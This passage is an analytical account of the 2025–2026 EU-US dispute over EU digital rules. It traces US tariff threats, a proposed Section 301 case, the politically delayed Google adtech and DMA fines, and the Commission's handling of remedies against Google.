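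On 25 August, four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened "substantial" additional tariffs, and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips, against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The chip threat seemed inconsistent with the deal he had just made, which was meant to sell more American AI chips to Europe. Ribera responded by threatening to give up the deal.

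On 5 September, within hours of the adtech fine on Google, Trump said he would be "forced" to start a Section 301 case to cancel such penalties. He did not start one that autumn, and the promised cut in car tariffs went ahead.

In November, Lutnick made a more specific offer. After he and Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels on the 24th, he said the US would deal with the steel and aluminium tariffs if the Europeans found a "balanced" approach to their digital rules. He said he was not asking them to abolish the rules. This was the first offer with obvious value for the EU's steelmakers, who faced a 50% tariff. It also carried little risk for Washington, which could keep the tariffs if enforcement did not change. Ribera called the offer "blackmail", and the Commission did not accept it.

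The US next threatened European service companies. On 16 December Greer's office accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives", in a post reproduced by Transport Topics. It named DHL, SAP, Mistral AI and other companies that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market. The list also included Spotify, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. Spotify was one of the companies that had lobbied hardest for action against Apple. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quoted the office's warning that American law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services", and cited an unnamed source who said a Section 301 investigation was being prepared. A Commission spokesperson replied that the rules "apply equally and fairly to all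 companies".

### The Section 301 investigation that Trump announced

The US opened Section 301 investigations covering the EU in March 2026, after the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, but they did not concern digital rules. Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes one set on excess manufacturing capacity and another, covering 60 economies, on forced labour. They are easy to mistake for the digital case because Greer was also pressing the EU on digital rules at the time. In April he told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation, as The Korea Times (2026) reported.

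Greer also said in April that the US was talking to the Commission "really for the first time ever, on DMA", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). His account is awkward for Ribera because he was in charge of tariffs and she had said a few weeks earlier that the DMA was "nothing related to trade", although the Commission could call the talks a regulatory dialogue. ITIF wanted a Section 301 case ready if the talks failed, and attached a list of luxury goods and vehicles to its report.

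On 16 June the European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151. The vote left open whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). That month Trump threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries planning digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Twenty-five members of Congress asked him on 21 July to open trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 case against the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

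The Commission fined Google two days later. Greer said the decision "creates uncertainty" for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US trade representative says* (2026). On 24 July Trump wrote that the US was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that he would start a Section 301 investigation. Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* also quotes his prediction that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow "at the earliest possible moment". Section 301 does not let him reverse an EU fine. According to Yicai, Trump also complained that the Commission had fined Google "without any explanation". The Commission had in fact published its reasons the day before.

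The Trade Representative has to open a case formally, so an announcement by the president is not enough. The digital case was still not on the Congressional Research Service's list in October 2026, almost three months after Trump's post, and it appears to have remained a threat in early December.

Meanwhile, the US returned to Lutnick's offer. On 22 October Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, shared a POLITICO report that the US had again warned it would keep tariffs on steel and various other European goods at their current level until the Commission enforced the DMA less strictly. Two people told POLITICO that the Commission had passed the message on to the member states the week before. The Commission declined to comment. It could soften enforcement without changing the law, and member states with large steel industries now knew what the US wanted in return for lowering the tariffs.

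By late November the Commission had rejected US accusations of industrial overproduction and told the US to respect the agreed 15% ceiling, Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. On 1 December, according to Euronews' *États-Unis : Washington veut surtaxer de 15 % les produits de l’UE* (2026), Washington wanted a 15% surcharge on EU goods, with steel already taxed at up to 50%. These disputes may explain the delay in the digital case, since the US does not need a finding against the DMA if it can raise tariffs on European goods through another investigation. Gaveas also reported that the European Parliament had secured safeguards in case the US broke its commitments. These safeguards give the EU a more practical way to respond to new tariffs than it had when Ribera first threatened to give up the deal.

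## The dispute inside the EU over how firmly to enforce

Ribera could refuse to bargain with Washington, but she needed her colleagues' agreement to fine a company. She planned to fine Google over its adtech business on Monday 1 September 2025, but the Commission suspended the decision that morning because she did not yet have that agreement. It adopted the decision on Friday 5 September.

### The first week of September 2025

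Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025), in *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*, reconstructed the first few days for the news service MLex. The Commission had been investigating Google since 2021 and began the adoption procedure in the last week of August. The timing was awkward because the US had not yet cut its tariff on European cars as promised. On Friday 29 August, Google learned that the decision would come on Monday.

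Over the weekend Gail Slater, the head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, emailed her counterpart in Brussels to suggest a delay. Ribera's staff refused. Early on Monday, hours before the planned announcement, Šefčovič moved to suspend the decision, and the Commission put it on hold without setting a new date.

Three people told Reuters on Tuesday that the Commission was waiting for the US to cut the car tariff, according to a report republished by Insurance Journal. Three sources also said Šefčovič had caused the delay by "asking questions" about the decision, and one expected the delay to last no more than a month. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, called the delay an alarming precedent.

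Šefčovič defended himself on Wednesday. He said he supported Ribera and her investigation, but called the case "complex" and said using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion.

### Who stopped the decision

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the block. MLex named Šefčovič and later added that von der Leyen's team had shelved the plan. A source told Euronews that the initiative came from Bjoern Seibert, von der Leyen's chief of staff (Corlin, *EU Commission hits Google with hefty €2.95 billion fine*). Andreas Schwab, a German member of the European Parliament, said the block went back to May. If he is right, the car tariff cannot be the whole explanation, because the deal promising to cut it did not exist then.

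The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened to cancel the fine. In *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*, Stieffatre quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that "no decision has been taken" and that in the College "all members have their say". The Commission also said that its cooperation with the US did not influence such internal procedures.

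This denial leaves open the possibility that Šefčovič objected, because no decision exists until the College adopts one, and a commissioner who has a say can object. His defence of the procedures the next day would also make little sense if he had not used them.

The accounts of Šefčovič's and Seibert's roles are compatible. *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the College normally adopts the competition commissioner's proposal by consensus, although a majority is enough. Šefčovič could therefore object but not veto. To keep the decision off the agenda, he needed help from the president's office, which controls it. *Ursula von der Leyen rinuncia alla sovranità digitale*, an Italian commentary published by Astrid, describes him as loyally carrying out von der Leyen's wishes. Still, the claim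 about Seibert rests on one unnamed source.

Slater's email is also easy to misread as a threat. Justice Department sources told MLex that Slater wanted the two authorities to coordinate their timing and keep the adtech cases out of the trade talks. The department was suing Google over much the same conduct, and a trial on remedies was due to begin on 22 September. On that account, Slater and Ribera agreed that the cases should be kept separate from the trade talks, but disagreed about whether fining Google during a tariff dispute would help to do that.

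### The finding and the fine

Google runs a tool that websites use to sell advertising space, tools that advertisers use to buy it, and AdX, an exchange where the two sides meet. In *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025), the European Commission said that Google dominated the markets for the selling tool and the buying tools, and had used both to favour AdX since at least 2014. The selling tool sent AdX, in advance, the value of the best rival bid it had to beat. The buying tools steered advertisers' bids towards AdX, and one of them, Google Ads, mostly avoided competing exchanges.

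The Commission set the fine under its 2006 guidelines, starting from AdX's turnover in the European Economic Area and taking account of how serious the abuse was and how long it had lasted. It then added 60% because Google was a repeat offender (Crofts and Hirst, 2025, *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup*). Without that increase, the fine would have been about €1.84 billion. Macfarlanes ranked the fine as the Commission's second largest, after the 2018 fine over Google's Android system. A week earlier, people had told Reuters to expect a "modest" fine. The draft amount is not public, but the delay does not seem to have made the fine smaller.

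The Commission also ordered Google to stop favouring AdX and gave it 60 days to propose a way of ending its conflicts of interest. Ribera went further in a statement the same day, saying that "at this stage" the only effective way to end the conflicts appeared to be "a structural remedy, such as selling some part of its adtech business" (quoted in MLex, *Google may need to sell part of adtech business*, 2025).

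EU law makes it difficult to order a sale. The Commission can do so only if no change in conduct would work equally well, or if any equally effective change would burden the company more than a sale. According to Macfarlanes, the Commission had never forced a sale on a company after a contested competition case. The European Publishers Council, whose complaint had led to the case, wanted decisive action, arguing that Google would "simply write off the fine as a cost of business".

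### Whether to wait

The best argument for delay was the car tariff. European carmakers stood to pay an extra $500 million for August alone if the US withheld the promised cut (Crofts, Hirst and colleagues, 2025, *EU’s retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers*). Brussels was also seeking better terms for metals, wine and spirits. Šefčovič asked people to think of Europeans' jobs and wellbeing, as his role required. The College decides collectively partly so that each commissioner's case is weighed against the others' responsibilities. Google's abuse had already lasted eleven years, so another month would have done little further harm to publishers.

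The US made the cut later that month despite the fine. The delay looks unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody in Brussels could have known that on the Monday.

Against this, MLex's reporters argued that the damage would come in later cases, because companies and governments had learned that political pressure could work even hours before a decision. They saw a pattern in the Commission's decisions. In November 2024, they wrote, Ribera's predecessor Margrethe Vestager had kept a competition fine on Meta down to €798 million to avoid angering the newly elected Trump. The Commission then pulled the first DMA fines on Apple and Meta as EU negotiators were arriving in Washington, and issued them a couple of weeks later. The tariff argument can justify a short delay before a known deadline, but it only weakly supports an open-ended one, because Washington can always offer more tariff relief or threaten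 new tariffs.

It is also doubtful that restraint would have gained the EU much. In *The EU must keep digital policy off the table*, Meyers (2025) compared the EU with two countries that had tried to please Trump. Britain had softened some of its technology policies, or presented existing decisions as concessions, and still faced a 10% tariff on most goods. Canada withdrew its digital services tax to restart trade talks, and Trump threatened it with higher tariffs anyway.

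Meyers did think the EU could offer gestures that conceded nothing, such as a dialogue with the US about the DMA, as long as it kept enforcing the law impartially. He was wrong to suggest, in July 2025, that technology was not an especially high priority for Trump. His warning that concessions would not secure a lasting deal has proved more accurate.

### The governments and the anti-coercion instrument

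The member states were divided too. When Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in return for softer digital rules at a meeting in November 2025, he said some EU trade ministers were less resistant than the Commission. His claim had some support, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the EU as split. Katherina Reiche, the German economy minister, said on the sidelines of the meeting that she favoured loosening the digital rules further, including the DMA and the DSA, according to razomua.media's *EU commissioner accuses US of blackmail over EU digital rules*, which relays POLITICO's reporting. Spain supported the rules.

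Reiche spoke on the day Lutnick made his offer, which gave Lutnick reason to think that continued pressure might work. The same month, South Korea abandoned its plan for a digital competition law under American pressure. Reiche may have wanted lighter regulation for domestic reasons, and Meyers himself thought that Europe's digital policies needed reform.

The commissioners were more united in public. Armangau's *EU must ‘stand by the promises made’ on digital rules* reports that Virkkunen stressed the importance of both laws when she met Lutnick and Greer, and that Šefčovič argued they applied equally to every company in the single market. Séjourné had spoken out against Trump's threat in August, and by December Šefčovič was promising to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty". His defence of the laws is consistent with his objection in September if he objected only to the timing. Those whom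 MLex called political pragmatists held much the same view, that the fine could wait until relations had settled.

The EU chose not to use its anti-coercion instrument in response to either Trump's threat in August or Lutnick's offer. Besides tariffs, the instrument allows the EU to restrict trade in services and foreign investment, and to limit American companies' access to public contracts and financial markets. Before the Commission can impose any of these measures, a qualified majority of member states must agree that coercion has taken place. That means at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population, which is harder to reach if Germany, the largest member state, is reluctant.

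Besides the risk of escalation, Schild pointed out that the instrument is mainly meant to deter, and that it had already failed to deter Lutnick from making his demand. As a medium-term alternative, he suggested that the EU identify the goods that the US buys from Europe and cannot easily replace, and strengthen its position in them. His reasoning is persuasive about 2025, but if the EU will not use its strongest trade measure even when the legal definition of coercion fits, other governments have less reason to fear that measure.

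### The Google fine under the DMA in 2026

The same dispute returned in 2026 over a different Google case. The Commission had opened DMA proceedings against Google in March 2024, on the same day as its proceedings against Apple and Meta. On 21 April 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission had postponed a fine in this case. osna.fm's *EU Postpones Major Fines Against Google Under Digital Markets Act Rules* says in its summary that officials had planned to impose it within days, while heise's *Halt of Google fine?* gives March as the planned date. According to heise, von der Leyen had personally intervened and suspended the fine indefinitely.

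On 5 May a group of civil society organisations wrote to her expressing "grave concern", but accepted that the Commission had not confirmed the decision (Check My Ads, 2026). The European Parliament had just passed a resolution asking the Commission to finish its DMA cases without political considerations. According to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, sources told the Austrian newspaper Der Standard later that month that the case had been complete for some time and that von der Leyen had held back the penalty to avoid antagonising Trump.

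All of this came from unnamed officials, though Handelsblatt's sources seem to have been well placed. On 21 July, Euronews' *Brussels preparing first Google digital rulebook fine media reports* (2026) relayed the newspaper's prediction that the Commission would fine Google about €1 billion that Thursday, with the College of Commissioners to decide the exact amount. The Commission fined Google €890 million that Thursday, 23 July.

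The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €460 million for displaying its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than those of rivals. It fined Google another €430 million for stopping app developers from freely directing customers to offers outside its Play Store. Google may charge a developer for bringing in a new customer, but the Commission found that its fees were too high and lasted too long.

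The decision came 28 months after the proceedings opened, more than twice as long as the Apple and Meta cases took. But the Commission did not wait for relations with Washington to improve. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported that the US was preparing new tariffs to replace a set about to expire. Asked about American objections, Ribera said it was the Commission's "duty and obligation" to see that EU laws "are fully respected", according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026).

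Since Ribera took office, reporters have described three political delays to DMA or competition fines: about two weeks for the Apple and Meta fines, four days for the adtech fine, and roughly three or four months for Google's DMA fine. The Commission imposed the fines each time. Political pressure has therefore probably affected when the Commission acts, but outsiders cannot tell whether it quietly dropped other cases before they reached this stage.

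The effect on the size of fines is harder to judge. The Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’* cites Handelsblatt's report that the fine planned for March was in the single-digit billions. By 25 May, Handelsblatt was reporting a planned fine in the high hundreds of millions of euros, according to Reuters' *EU plans to fine Google high triple-digit million euro sum, Handelsblatt reports* (2026). If both reports were accurate, the Commission cut the fine during the delay. It said only that it had weighed the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches.

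*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. Google also paid less for restricting app developers than Apple, a company of similar size, paid for a similar breach in 2025. The cases differ in detail, but the comparison does not suggest that the Commission became tougher after its first decisions.

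The decision also made further penalties less likely. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) described it as containing an "off-ramp", because the Commission called Google's proposed search changes substantial progress. Talks would continue on how the decision applied to Google's AI-generated search summaries. Google said the changes would force it to remove features that Europeans liked. Some of the businesses that the order was meant to help were also unhappy with the changes. CER's *Joint Industry Statement DMA compliance after Google search decision* (2026), published by a European railway association, welcomed the finding but warned that Google's solutions could favour online intermediaries over companies that sell directly to customers.

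### What became of the adtech remedy

Ribera kept pressing for a sale for several weeks after the September 2025 fine. In New York on 19 September, she said Google should sell parts of the business and called for a "joint outcome" with the US (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025, *Google’s adtech abuse warrants ‘joint’ EU-US solution, Ribera says*). In October she repeated that a structural remedy seemed necessary (The Next Web, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

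In November, Google offered to let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders and to make its tools work better with those of rivals, but it did not offer a sale. Ribera said on 18 November that Google had been "a little bit more serious", according to Bloomberg's *EU’s Ribera Weighs ‘Serious’ Google Offer in Ad Tech Probe* (2025). She also said that a partial sale "has never been" the only remedy under consideration, PYMNTS reported. This was technically true, because her September statement had included the words "at this stage" and the Commission had promised to assess Google's offer first, but it was a clear change of emphasis. She spoke six days before Lutnick's steel offer, so she cannot have been responding to it.

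In March 2026 the Commission gave itself more time. In September Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of the adtech market, ruled in the American case that a break-up was "neither realistic nor needed", which removed the prospect of a joint sale. According to *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026), she instead ordered Google to connect its tools to a rival auction system, let publishers move their data to competitors, and stop using rules and bidding privileges that favoured its exchange. The Commission had objected to some of the same practices.

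According to Crofts (2026), in *Google's US adtech win gives EU new remedy headache*, the ruling left the Commission to choose between accepting a similar remedy and pursuing a sale at the risk of a backlash from Washington. Selling only the European part would also be difficult because Google's buying tools, selling tools and exchange work as one global system. The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google's ad tech* cites a POLITICO report that several people involved in the complaint no longer saw a workable way to do it. Anthony Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, said that structural remedies were "very difficult" in such cases and that this one would be hard whatever the state of transatlantic relations.

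Whelan's explanation is plausible, and the American ruling supports it. But the same obstacle existed in September 2025, when Ribera was calling for a sale, and the Commission has not explained what changed. PYMNTS's *EU Lawmakers Press Brussels to Keep Breakup Option Open* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to keep the option of a structural remedy. Schwab complained that the Commission kept giving Google more time to extend its market power. A year after the fine, the Commission was still assessing the plan Google had submitted in November.
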